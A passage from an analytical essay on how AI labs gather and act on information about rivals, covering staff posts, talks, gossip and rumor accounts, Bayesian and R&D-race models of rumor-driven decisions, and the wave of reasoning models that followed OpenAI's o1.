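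An executive risks almost nothing by saying such things, often to investors, customers and politicians who cannot check them. Altman's remark was somewhat better evidence than ordinary boasting because he gave a count and a date. A specialist could infer from it that OpenAI's leadership had recently seen something it ranked with its three or so greatest advances, but not that the advance concerned reasoning. Altman may not have meant competitors to draw any conclusion.

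### Lectures and conference talks

Researchers who speak at universities and conferences mostly present published work. A specialist can learn from these talks which of those results the speakers think matter most, and why.

In January 2024 Brown gave a seminar at Harvard on CICERO, a Diplomacy program that combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. On May 23, nearly four months before OpenAI announced o1, he gave a lecture at the University of Washington titled *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*. According to its abstract, the lecture would cover the key role of search and planning in poker, Go and Diplomacy, and then how this research might improve "machine learning models more broadly."

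His slides for a later guest lecture at Stanford (2026) show the evidence behind this argument. For years, research labs entered poker programs in an annual competition that turned into a contest to build ever larger models. In 2015 Brown's university, Carnegie Mellon, matched its program against four top professionals over 80,000 hands, with $120,000 in prize money for the players. The program lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). The next slides cover the importance of planning and the 2017 rematch, played by Libratus, one of the first programs to defeat top humans. Another slide compares DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero with and without search during play, and labels the full system superhuman.

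All of these results were public by 2017, but the 2024 lecture showed that Brown still believed, ten months after joining OpenAI, that they would carry over to other models. A listener who remembered the hiring notice might have guessed, correctly, that the project was going well. The evidence for that guess was weak, though, because researchers often lecture on the work that made them famous, and Brown could have given much the same talk if the project had been stuck.

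Once a lab has released a product, its researchers can say more. At the OpenAI forum event in October 2024, Parascandolo, a team leader, said that OpenAI's models could think for "a couple of hours maybe" and that the goal was for them to think for a very long time. He compared this with the seven years that the mathematician Andrew Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem. The o1 charts had already shown that more thinking time improved results, and his remarks added how far OpenAI wanted to extend it. More recently, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Brown argued that single-number benchmark scores hide how performance grows with computing power. He was proposing a way to evaluate models, and rivals could learn little from the talk about what OpenAI would build next.

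Sutskever's talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 reached a far larger audience. He had left OpenAI to co-found a new lab, Safe Superintelligence. *Pre training Is Dead*, a page with a transcript, quotes him as saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He argued that computing power keeps growing while data does not, "because we have but one internet." He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the supply had peaked. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected agents and synthetic data (training data that models produce) to come next, and warned that models capable of real reasoning would be less predictable. He introduced this part as speculation.

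Specialists had heard most of this before. Sutskever had already told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, and *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* called the admission a big deal because he was perhaps the most influential champion of scaling. OpenAI had also released o1-preview three months before the talk. At NeurIPS he added his authority and an explanation: a shortage of data. He gave no measurements to test the claim against, and as the founder of a new lab he had an interest in people believing that his larger competitors' main method was reaching its limits.

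His qualification, "as we know it," turned out to matter. According to Mark Chen, OpenAI was strengthening its pre-training a year later. A lab that took the talk as a reason to stop investing in pre-training would have misjudged at least one major rival.

### Private talk

Researchers tell one another some things they never publish, especially how hard they think a problem is. Brown told Latent Space that he had expected the reasoning problem to take a long time, and that Sutskever had suggested it might not be that hard. Sutskever was right. A remark like that doesn't describe a method, but from someone with his record it could change what a listener is willing to try.

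The most informative public account of gossip between labs is Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He writes that some AI companies are "pretty good at tracking the rumors about their competitors," and that he often gets great gossip about one company from friends at another. The people he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what looks to him like important proprietary information.

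Buck estimates that the private information he would get from working at a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise know roughly 2.5 months from now. The AI company staff he has asked gave a similar median answer, but he did not run a proper survey and says he is not very sure of the figure.

This number may not apply to a rival lab, because Buck is asking what would help him make AI go well. He ranks knowledge of how companies do safety training first, knowledge of model capabilities second, and algorithms and architecture last, whereas a competitor would be most interested in the algorithms. His estimate also accounts for the rumors he already hears from friends, so someone without those friends would presumably gain more from the job.

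Buck's examples suggest that gossip spreads some research secrets but leaves large gaps. He says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. But he has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The quality of DeepSeek's V3 model also seems to have surprised employees of American labs, perhaps because they had fewer friends at DeepSeek. Buck concludes that leading companies share relatively little knowledge that is not also public.

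Even a well-informed source may not change anyone's mind. A competing lab hired an OpenAI researcher who was unimpressed by the Strawberry models, and it changed its research agenda only after OpenAI announced o1. People can share any kind of information in private, including methods, but they also pass on their opinion of what matters.

### The public rumor trade

By 2026 a large audience was following rumors about AI models as entertainment. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, published that August, describes how a story usually spreads on X. An account called "leo," with more than 34,000 followers, might post a leak. "Chubby," an account run by Kim Isenberg with more than 130,000 followers, might then pass it on, and writers, investors and company founders add speculation. Other accounts do more original work. TestingCatalog posts about unreleased models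 and features, and Tibor Blaho finds them by reverse engineering software.

Axios describes users who suspected that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model on some accounts and took this as a sign of an imminent release. It also describes how an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, OpenAI's coding product, set off so much speculation about the Astra model's release date that some people turned to numerology.

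Most of this gossip concerns release dates because leakers mainly see preparations for a launch. Before a company launches a model, it has to prepare its apps and usually tests the model on some users. This leaves names and settings in the software, and some users notice unfamiliar answers. By then, the company has already made its main research decisions and done most of the training. A decision to spend computing power on a new training method leaves no trace in an app. Leakers also focus on release dates because most of their followers want to know when they can use the next model.

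A rival can use a release date to time its own launch, but it learns little about what to research. It learns more if its staff can try difficult problems on a model that is still being tested and judge the answers. This is better evidence of the model's ability than any post, although the staff still have to guess which company made it and how.

The accounts sometimes make claims about research, which are much harder to check. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had finished training a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. By the time Axios wrote about it, news accounts were repeating the theory with siren emojis. Jimmy Apples' 2023 claim about AGI spread in a similar way. Altman repeated it on Reddit, then edited his comment to say that he was only picking up on the meme and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit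 comment. Axios calls the rumor mill "noisy and sometimes wrong," but gives no figures for how often it is wrong.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Who speaks | What it usually carries | Ease of faking | Who hears it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff posts | Named researchers | Interests and plans, occasionally a result | Easy, at some risk to reputation | Everyone at once |
| Hiring and job notices | Labs and team leaders | Subjects on which a lab is adding staff | Notices fairly easy, actual hires hard | Applicants and former employers |
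| Executive remarks | Chief executives and senior scientists | Broad direction, confidence, sometimes timing | Easy | The audience or interviewer |
| Lectures and conference talks | Researchers | Which published results matter, sometimes the next goal | Hard for results that experts can check, easy for forecasts | People in the room |
| Private talk | Current and former staff | Anything, including method information | Easy, at the risk of losing a friend's trust | Friends, some of them at rival labs |
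| Leaker accounts | Mostly pseudonymous posters | Model names, features and release dates | Bare claims easy, traces in software harder | Followers on X |

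## How a rumor becomes a research decision

OpenAI's rivals had to decide whether the November 2023 reports about Q* justified spending money on research of their own.

In a hypothetical example, a lab gives a research direction a 10% chance of working. A serious attempt costs $50 million, and success is worth $300 million. The expected value of the attempt, meaning the average result weighted by probability, is 0.10 × $300 million − $50 million = −$20 million, so the lab doesn't pursue it. The chance of success would have to be at least one in six for the lab to break even.

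Then a newspaper reports that a rival has made the direction work. The lab can revise its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In odds form, the rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a report like this would appear half the time if the direction worked and a tenth of the time if it didn't. The ratio is 5, and multiplying the odds by it gives 5 to 9, which is a chance of 5/14, or about 36%. The attempt now has an expected value of (5/14) × 300 − 50, or about +$57 million.

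The ratio doesn't depend on how exciting the report is. It is close to 1 for a claim as safe as "making progress on reasoning," so that claim should not change anyone's plans.

### When the report leaves out the recipe

So far we have assumed that the lab knows what to build. Suppose instead that the report doesn't say which of four equally likely recipes, such as tree search or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the rival used. The lab tries them in turn, at $50 million each, until one works. The search costs $125 million on average if one of them works and $200 million if none does. With a 36% chance of success and a payoff of $300 million, the plan's expected value in millions of dollars is (5/14) × (300 − 125) − (9/14) × 200, a loss of about $66 million. Stopping early would still lose money on average, because even a single attempt has only a 9% chance of success and an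 expected loss of about $23 million.

A released product is much stronger evidence. If a release is a hundred times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or about a 92% chance that the claim is true. The same four-recipe search now gains about $144 million.

| What the lab has heard | Chance that the direction works | Expected value if it knows the recipe | Expected value with four possible recipes |
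|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | −$20m | −$163m |
| A press report | 36% | +$57m | −$66m |
| A released product | 92% | +$225m | +$144m |

A partial hint about method can matter as much as better evidence that the result exists. If a second rumor rules out two of the four recipes, the search at 36% goes from a $66 million loss to a gain of about $16 million. The July 2024 report that Strawberry was a form of post-training was such a hint.

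Suppose the lab can first test each recipe on a small model for $5 million, and that these tests detect a working recipe 70% of the time and never pass a bad one, which is a generous assumption. Testing all four costs $20 million, and the lab makes a full attempt only if one passes. On average, this plan loses about $2.5 million before the press report and gains about $42 million after it. If all four tests fail, the chance that one of the recipes works drops from 36% to 14%, and the lab should stop.

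After a release, the lab should still run the small tests, but it should go ahead with the full search even if they all fail, because the chance would still be about 77% and the search would still be worth $88 million. The calculation therefore predicts that vague rumors lead to small probes and releases lead to full programs. OpenAI's rivals would run a few experiments after the Q* reports and start a major effort after o1.

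The prediction depends on small tests being informative, but DeepSeek's early trials of reinforcement learning show that such tests can mislead. If the tests detect a working recipe only 20% of the time, running them loses money even after the press report.

### Fear of falling behind, and evidence the lab already has

Suppose the lab will lose $200 million of existing business if the rival has the method and the lab can't match it. Success is now worth $500 million, counting the business it saves, and the four-recipe search at 36% goes from a loss of $66 million to a gain of about $5 million. The lab has learned nothing more about whether the method works. Because nobody can check the estimate of lost business in advance, a worried executive can justify almost any project by increasing it.

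Economists disagree about how firms respond to being behind. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticized earlier models in which a firm's accumulated knowledge did not affect its behavior during a race. In his model it does, and under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up. His model seems closer to AI research, where a lab that has spent years on a problem keeps its code, data and experienced staff even if a rival solves it first.

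A lab's unpublished results also change the calculation. Suppose a lab has already run an experiment and got a promising result that was three times as likely if the direction works as if it doesn't. Its starting probability that the direction works is then 25% instead of 10%, and the same press report raises it to about 63%. The full four-recipe search now has an expected gain of about $34 million, so the rumor justifies a full program at this lab but only small tests at a lab without that result.

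Outsiders can't easily tell whether a rumor changed a lab's research direction, because the lab that reacts most strongly may be the one that was already closest to starting the work, and its own evidence stays private.

### A rival's success as news about difficulty

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models firms racing towards a discovery without knowing its hazard rate, which is the chance of making the discovery in a given period if nobody has made it yet. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm is further behind and less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought. Choi sums up this encouraging effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" The firm may try harder or give up, depending on which effect is larger.

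In the illustrative calculation, a rival's lead would reduce the $300 million prize. After the press report, the attempt is still worthwhile for a lab that knows the recipe if the prize is above $140 million. After a release, even searching through four recipes is worthwhile if the prize is above $143 million.

*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) studies how firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their research spending and may leave the race. A credible report of a rival's success can reverse this decline, even for a team whose own experiments have gone badly. Ilya Sutskever's suggestion to Noam Brown that reasoning might not be so hard was a judgment about the hazard rate, the chance of a success in a given period if it hasn't happened yet. But the suggestion came from a colleague rather than a rival, and no result supported it.

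Choi's argument fits AI labs fairly well because they use similar hardware and hire from the same pool of researchers, so one lab's success is evidence about another's chances. It fits less well when the follower has much less computing power. The firms in his argument also learn of a rival's actual success, whereas a lab that hears a rumor has to allow for the chance that it is false. The bad news of a rival's lead probably matters less in AI than in a race for a single patent, since several labs can sell reasoning models at once.

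### Herding, and why five articles can count as one

Labs watch what their rivals do as well as what they say. An information cascade begins when it makes sense for people to copy those who chose before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favor B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A.

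The second person has a tip for B. She infers that the first person had a tip for A, so the two tips cancel out and she chooses A because of the 51%. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people choose A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often people go wrong by following earlier decisions. In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the first two adopt, the third does so even against her own evidence, and so does everyone after her. When each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, even a group of 1,000 settles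 on the correct choice only about 81% of the time, because most of their evidence never affects their choices.

AI labs meet some of the conditions for a cascade. A lab can see that a rival is hiring for reasoning research, but not the experiments behind the decision. A third lab that sees two competitors hiring might set aside its own discouraging results without knowing that the second competitor had copied the first. Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that when the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows, so a move by a lab with a strong reputation could have an outsized effect.

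Two features of AI research should weaken herding. Banerjee showed that a larger reward for being first encourages people to rely on their own evidence, though they may still follow others if enough have made the same choice. He also suggested that herding is less likely when people can vary how much they invest, because others can then judge how confident they are. Labs can vary how much computing power they give a project, but their rivals seldom see the amount. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) argues that flexible investment does not eliminate herds when investors can also choose when to move, as labs can.

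Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the evidence of the first few people. A small amount of public information can break one, even after thousands have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that when evidence is 75% reliable, an average of ten public disclosures per 1,000 people raises the share of correct outcomes from 81% to 98%. A disclosure like DeepSeek's published account of its trouble with tree search could stop labs from adopting that method just because other labs have.

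News coverage can create a false impression of agreement in a similar way. If five reports are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 5, the lab multiplies its odds by 5 five times, which raises its estimate from 10% to 99.7%. If all five come from the same anonymous person, either all of them would appear or none would, so the lab should multiply only once, which raises its estimate to 36%. The accounts of Mira Murati's message about Q* were repetitions of this kind. Reports from two newsrooms with separate sources would raise the estimate to about 74%, but sources who work in the same office and hear the same gossip are only partly independent.

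In *The Economics of Rumours*, Banerjee (1993) studied people who hear that someone has invested in a project, but not whether that person knew anything about its returns. He found that some of those who hear the rumor will not invest, so it cannot mislead everybody. How much of the rumor's value survives repetition depends on how it travels, according to Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, which share its title.

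Suppose the project has a 10% chance of being good, only the first investor knows whether it is, and each investor has a 20% chance of investing regardless. When the first one invests, the chance that the project is good rises to 36%, as in the press report example. If people hear of the project only because the previous person invested, the figure stays at 36% however long the chain gets. Reading only the fifth article is therefore as informative as reading only the first, but reading both adds nothing. If everyone already knows about the project and sees only what the previous person did, any of them could have started the investing for unrelated reasons, so the figure falls to about 14% by the fifth investor.

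A lab should try to trace a story to its origin before counting how many people repeat it. An article that cites a named document is still evidence about that document, but a post saying that "everyone" is working on something may not come from anyone informed.

### Waiting for someone else to try

A lab can also let its rivals run the experiment. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyzes players who divide their effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. If the risky option is good, it pays out at random times, and the first payout proves to every player that it is good. Until then, each unsuccessful trial makes them all a little more pessimistic.

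Each player bears the full cost of its own trials, but every player benefits from the results. Players therefore experiment too little, because each would rather the others did more. Keller and colleagues found that, in the equilibrium where all players behave alike, the total amount of experimentation before the players give up does not depend on how many players there are.

Their formulas show how large the effect can be. Suppose safe work earns a lab 1 unit a year, while a good risky direction earns an average of 4, with one breakthrough per ten years of one lab's full effort. With a discount rate of 10% a year, a single lab gives up when it thinks the chance of success has fallen to about 14%. Five labs that shared their gains would continue until that chance reached about 5%. Starting from 36% and without a breakthrough, the cooperating labs would put in about 23 lab-years of work, while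 five labs acting separately would put in about 12, the same total as one lab working alone.

This could help explain why a promising direction gets little attention for years and then attracts every major lab within months. Keller and colleagues give the example of oil companies exploring a new site, where the first company to find oil brings in all the others. Waiting is especially attractive in AI if a follower can catch up quickly, as Bob McGrew says several labs did with reasoning.

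Two of the model's assumptions fit AI labs poorly. In the model, players see each other's actions and results, but labs hide most of theirs. One player's success also doesn't hurt the others, whereas a lab that waits may lose customers and staff to the one that succeeds. The model therefore probably overstates how willing leading labs are to wait. It may describe smaller labs better, since they are less likely to be first and can save more by copying.

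### The failures nobody announces

Labs have little reason to tell rivals about their dead ends. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modeled two firms that start on a risky project and can switch to a safer one. A firm that finds the risky project is a dead end switches without saying so, and its rival keeps wasting time on it. A firm that hears of no success may also suspect that its rival has found a dead end, and abandon a project that would have worked.

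In a 2013 version of the paper, Akcigit and Liu estimated the losses from this secrecy using figures based on the drug industry. In their simulation, the two firms together spent an average of 14.9 years of research and $499 million on each successful risky drug, compared with 11 years and $382 million if they shared their findings. The model is stylized, and AI experiments usually take less time than drug trials, so the size of the loss may be different for AI labs. But AI labs also have an incentive to hide failures, especially when they want to pursue their next idea without competition. DeepSeek, which published its failed attempts, is an exception.

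Hidden failures also make rumors of success less informative than they look. In the illustrative calculation, one team would produce an exciting report half the time if the direction worked and a tenth of the time if it didn't. Now suppose ten teams at different labs try it independently, and outsiders hear only that at least one of them is excited. Such a report is almost certain if the direction works, but there is still a 65% chance that at least one team will have a misleading early result if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5, and the report raises the lab's estimate from 10% to only about 15%. That is below the one-in-six chance a $50 million attempt needs to break even, even if the lab knows the recipe.

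## What competitors did before and after o1

In the illustrative calculation, a vague rumor justified a few small tests and a released product justified a full research program. If OpenAI's rivals behaved that way, they would have begun serious work on reasoning models after OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, rather than after the first Q* report 295 days earlier. Published papers, release dates and the recollections of people at the labs allow a rough check, though they are better evidence about large programs than about small tests, which leave few traces outside a lab.

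### What rivals already had

In February 2024, seven months before o1, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek later used to train R1. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average score of a group of answers, so training takes much less memory.

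The team tried GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, the set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of grade-school problems. The reinforcement learning used only English material, but the model also improved on a Chinese test, from 84.6% to 88.8%, so it had evidently learned something more general than how to answer its training questions.

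These gains were useful, but five percentage points was a weak reason to reorganize a lab, and DeepSeek's later trials on small models were discouraging. For a lab that already had GRPO, the most valuable thing OpenAI published about o1 was probably its chart of accuracy against training compute.

The Q* reports probably did not prompt DeepSeekMath, even though the paper came out within 100 days of the first one. Before any reinforcement learning, the team had collected 35.5 million web pages in four rounds, tested the data on smaller models, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The reports could have encouraged the reinforcement learning, which came last, but the project must already have been under way when they appeared.

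Google also had relevant work. An August 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, three of whom had a Google DeepMind affiliation, found that adapting the use of test-time compute to each problem was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and picking the best. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra test-time compute let it outperform a model 14 times its size. This gave Google a commercial reason to spend more on generating answers and less on building larger models. But the researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train a model to write long chains of thought, so they had only part of what OpenAI had.

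A paper also doesn't show how much a large company is investing in an idea. A few researchers can write one while the company uses nearly all its computing power for other projects.

### The 295 days of rumor

The chronology in *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* lists no rival reasoning model before November 2024. The closest was probably a pair of specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 that together they had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof had learned through reinforcement learning to write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Google therefore had a strong result with automatically checked rewards two months before o1, but neither system was a general-purpose language model that the public could use.

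Rivals may have been working on reasoning models during those 295 days even though they released none. OpenAI didn't release one in that time either, although Noam Brown says the team had convincing results by October or November 2023. A rival that got equally good results in the spring of 2024 and took as long to turn them into a product would not have had it ready by September.

DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview. The period between the first Q* report and o1 was more than four times as long, so if the rumor had been as useful to rivals as the release was, we might expect at least one of them to have finished a model in that time. Any research the rumor prompted was too small, too poorly directed or too early to produce a competing model before o1.

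November 2023 may well have been too early for a lab to act on the Q* reports. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from an online textbook on training language models, cites several sources for the view that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with base models (the models produced by pre-training) from about 2024 onwards. If that is right, a lab that took the reports seriously could have tried roughly the right method, seen it fail on a weak base model and given up. To an outsider, that lab would look the same as one that had ignored the rumor.

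### The releases after o1

After September 2024, rivals released reasoning models in quick succession.

| Model | Lab | Release date | Days after o1-preview | Days after the first Q* report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 69 | 364 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 98 | 393 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 | 425 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January 20, 2025 | 130 | 425 |
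| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 165 | 460 |

RLHF Book gives the same date for R1 and Kimi k1.5, and a blog post from that day, *deepseek R1 Kimi k1.5* (2025), discusses both papers. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* lists reasoning models from three more labs in the same period: Alibaba's QwQ in November, Zhipu's GLM-Zero at the end of the year and xAI's Grok 3 in February.

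The gaps in the table start from a product launch, but follower lag starts from the first result, which OpenAI had in the autumn of 2023. Measured from then, DeepSeek was about a year behind with its preview and about 15 months behind with R1. Bob McGrew remarked that reasoning spread to other labs in a few months. Rivals did move quickly once they could see a product, but by then OpenAI had been ahead for most of a year.

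The last date in the table is the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic had more information available than the others. DeepSeek had published R1's parameters and a detailed paper on its training 35 days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic is unlikely to have done all the work in five weeks, so it had probably started before R1 came out. The date does not show whether it had also started before o1.

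### What people at the labs have said

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, offers the clearest comparison of before and after o1. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had bet on long context, meaning models that can read very long texts. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin* quotes his slogan, "Lossless long context is everything," and traces the idea to October 2023, a month before the Q* reports, when the first Kimi accepted 200,000 characters of input. In the same interview, Yang argued that fine-tuning, or further training after pre-training, shouldn't exist in the long run, nearly the opposite of what OpenAI was doing.

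While o1 was still new, Moonshot released an updated chatbot that it said could "think and reflect." Jiang's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*, compared its problem-solving with o1's. At a later media event, described in KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, Moonshot's founder, Yang, spoke of a paradigm shift, but he expected leading models to keep gaining from pre-training for another half to a full generation. Kimi k1.5 followed in January. Its technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), cites OpenAI's o1 for the idea of applying reinforcement learning to chains of thought.

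Flood Sung, who co-wrote the report, said in a Chinese-language post after the release that the team had worked from o1 and from public talks by OpenAI researchers. He also recalled that a Moonshot co-founder had seen long chains of thought work on arithmetic more than a year earlier, but that the company had prioritized long context, largely because generating long answers cost more than processing long inputs. Moonshot therefore had some evidence of its own when the Q* reports appeared, but it still waited for o1.

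Sung's account is better evidence of redirection than any release date, because he explains why the company changed course. It also shows the value of knowing both that an approach works and how it works. The team learned from o1 that the expense was worthwhile, and the talks helped it decide what to build. Its earlier work on long context was still useful. The k1.5 report describes long context as a key ingredient, and a model that writes thousands of words before answering has to keep track of them all.

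In Noam Brown's story, the lab that hired an unimpressed OpenAI researcher also changed course only after o1, even though it had far better information than anyone could get from Reuters. But Brown is describing another company's decision, and the story makes his own project look good.

The evidence on Google is mixed. *New Competitors Chase OpenAI in Reasoning AI Race*, a late November 2024 article in The Information, cited two people involved who said that Google and Microsoft had "scrambled to catch up" after o1. Microsoft was apparently unprepared even though it had been OpenAI's main partner for years.

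But Google must have begun at least some of its work on reasoning software before o1's release in September. A news report written within weeks of the release, which OODA Loop republished, said that several Google teams had been making progress on such software "in recent months." The same report said some people at DeepMind worried about falling behind. Both accounts can be true if o1 turned several modest projects into an urgent one.

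The report also said that Google's software paused for several seconds, considered a number of related prompts without showing them to the user, and then summarized what looked like the best response. This is closer to the methods Snell and colleagues had compared than to a model trained by reinforcement learning to think at length. The report added that Google was slower than OpenAI to release AI products, partly because of ethical concerns and competing interests within the company. Google's 98-day gap may therefore reflect its caution as much as its research.

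DeepSeek is the strongest case for independent discovery. After R1 came out, Mark Chen of OpenAI congratulated the company and said its paper showed that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen could compare the paper with OpenAI's unpublished methods, so he was well placed to say that the ideas overlapped, but less so to say how DeepSeek's researchers arrived at them. They had published GRPO before o1, but they also had four months to study OpenAI's announcement before they finished R1.

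Other labs had been guessing whether R1's recipe was close to OpenAI's. With his compliment, Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, also told them that it was in some important respects.

In a November 2023 post, Yann LeCun guessed that Q* was OpenAI's attempt at planning and claimed that nearly every top lab was working on it and that some had published results. A month before the Reuters story about Q*, LeCun (2023) had already written that language models have "very limited reasoning and planning abilities" and that larger models and more data would not fix this. The researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2023), also said nine days after the Reuters story that planning was visibly the missing piece.

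Competitors agreed on the problem but not on how to solve it. LeCun thought that planning would have to replace next-word prediction, whereas o1 plans by predicting more words. His employer, Meta, is not on the list of labs that had released reasoning models by February 2025. An executive who says that everyone is working on planning may be describing many incompatible projects.

OpenAI may have overestimated how much its rivals knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, if the hearsay that Buck passed on is right. He counts the method among the few important secrets that a single company has held, but that claim is ambiguous. DeepSeek certainly knew that reinforcement learning could improve a model's mathematics, because it had published a paper about it. It and others may not have known how far the gains would go with longer chains of thought and more computing power.

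Jerry Tworek, who worked on the project from Q* to o1 and has since left OpenAI, thinks the company made mistakes and moved too slowly to keep its head start, while Google made many good decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He was talking about the whole contest between the companies, and he was vague about the mistakes. But he raises a problem with follower lag as a measure, because the gap can shrink when the leader slows down, even if the follower has learned nothing from the leader.

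### Rumor, release or convergence

Three explanations fit these facts: the Q* rumors led rivals to work on reasoning models, the release of o1 led them to do so, or the labs were converging on these models anyway.

The evidence is weakest for the rumors. They could have prompted the Google projects that were making progress by the autumn of 2024, or the study by Snell and colleagues, since either could have begun after November 2023. But none of the people quoted above said that the Q* reports made them start. Moonshot and the lab that hired the OpenAI researcher both waited despite having evidence beyond the rumors. Demis Hassabis had announced Google's plan to combine language models with AlphaGo's methods five months before the first Q* story, so the rumor can't have given Google the idea.

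The rumors may still have led to small tests. A lab that spent a few weeks on tree search in December 2023 would have had little reason to mention it if the tests failed, or if they succeeded but managers did not follow up.

The release explains much more, including Moonshot's change of direction, the scramble at Google and Microsoft, and the timing of the new models. If each of the seven rival labs had released its first reasoning model at a random time in the 460 days from the first Q* report to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability that all seven releases would fall in the 165 days after o1-preview would be (165/460)⁷, or about 1 in 1,300.

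That figure makes the case look stronger than it is, because the dates would not have been spread evenly. Base models were improving, which made success more likely over time for every lab. The period also ends with one of the releases, which makes the cluster look tighter than it would in a longer window. A lab might also have already had a working model and released it only after o1 showed that customers would wait for an answer. In that case, o1 would have changed the lab's product plans but not its research.

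The o1 release doesn't explain as well how DeepSeek had a preview ready in 69 days. A team starting from scratch would have had to gather problems with checkable answers, write the training code and find settings that worked. DeepSeek had done at least some of this for its February paper. This suggests that a release can lead a lab to turn a side project into its main one, even without giving it a new idea.

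So many labs had the ingredients for o1 because they had converged on the same idea. Sequoia Capital introduced its interview with the o1 team by calling the combination of language models and AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. The labs also shared people. The researchers who compared step-by-step and answer-only grading at DeepMind in 2022 later noted that they were "now at OpenAI." And if base models became good enough at about the same time everywhere, many teams would have found that the same old idea had started to work.

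Later experiments support this last point. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* recounts that Sea AI Lab tested several base models and found that they already corrected their own mistakes before any reinforcement learning, and that the training made them do so more often. In another experiment, researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards, and its mathematics score still improved by 21%, compared with 29% with real rewards. If pre-training had already provided much of the ability, a rival with a good base model needed less from OpenAI than the secrecy around o1 suggested. The random-reward result comes from a single model, though, and may not hold for others.

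Convergence does not explain why employees at Google and Microsoft described a scramble, or why Moonshot left a promising result unused for a year. A lab that was about to build a reasoning model anyway should have had less catching up to do. Tworek's account of how labs work helps explain the delay. He says that researchers on very high salaries avoid risking their jobs on unpopular ideas, and that rigid teams make it hard to work across a company. Several people at a lab can believe in a research direction for years without being able to get the lab's computing power moved to it.

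The last two explanations are probably both partly right, to degrees that vary by lab. The techniques were already spreading before o1, and its release persuaded managers to fund them on a large scale. DeepSeek probably needed the least persuading and Moonshot a good deal more. Google falls somewhere between them, and there is too little evidence to place Anthropic.

### GPT-3 and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

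Two other cases help us judge how much to infer from a short gap. The first is GPT-3, whose spread Ben Cottier studied for Rethink Priorities. Rivals could read OpenAI's paper on the model from the start, but DeepMind still took seven months to surpass GPT-3, and Meta took nearly two years to replicate it.

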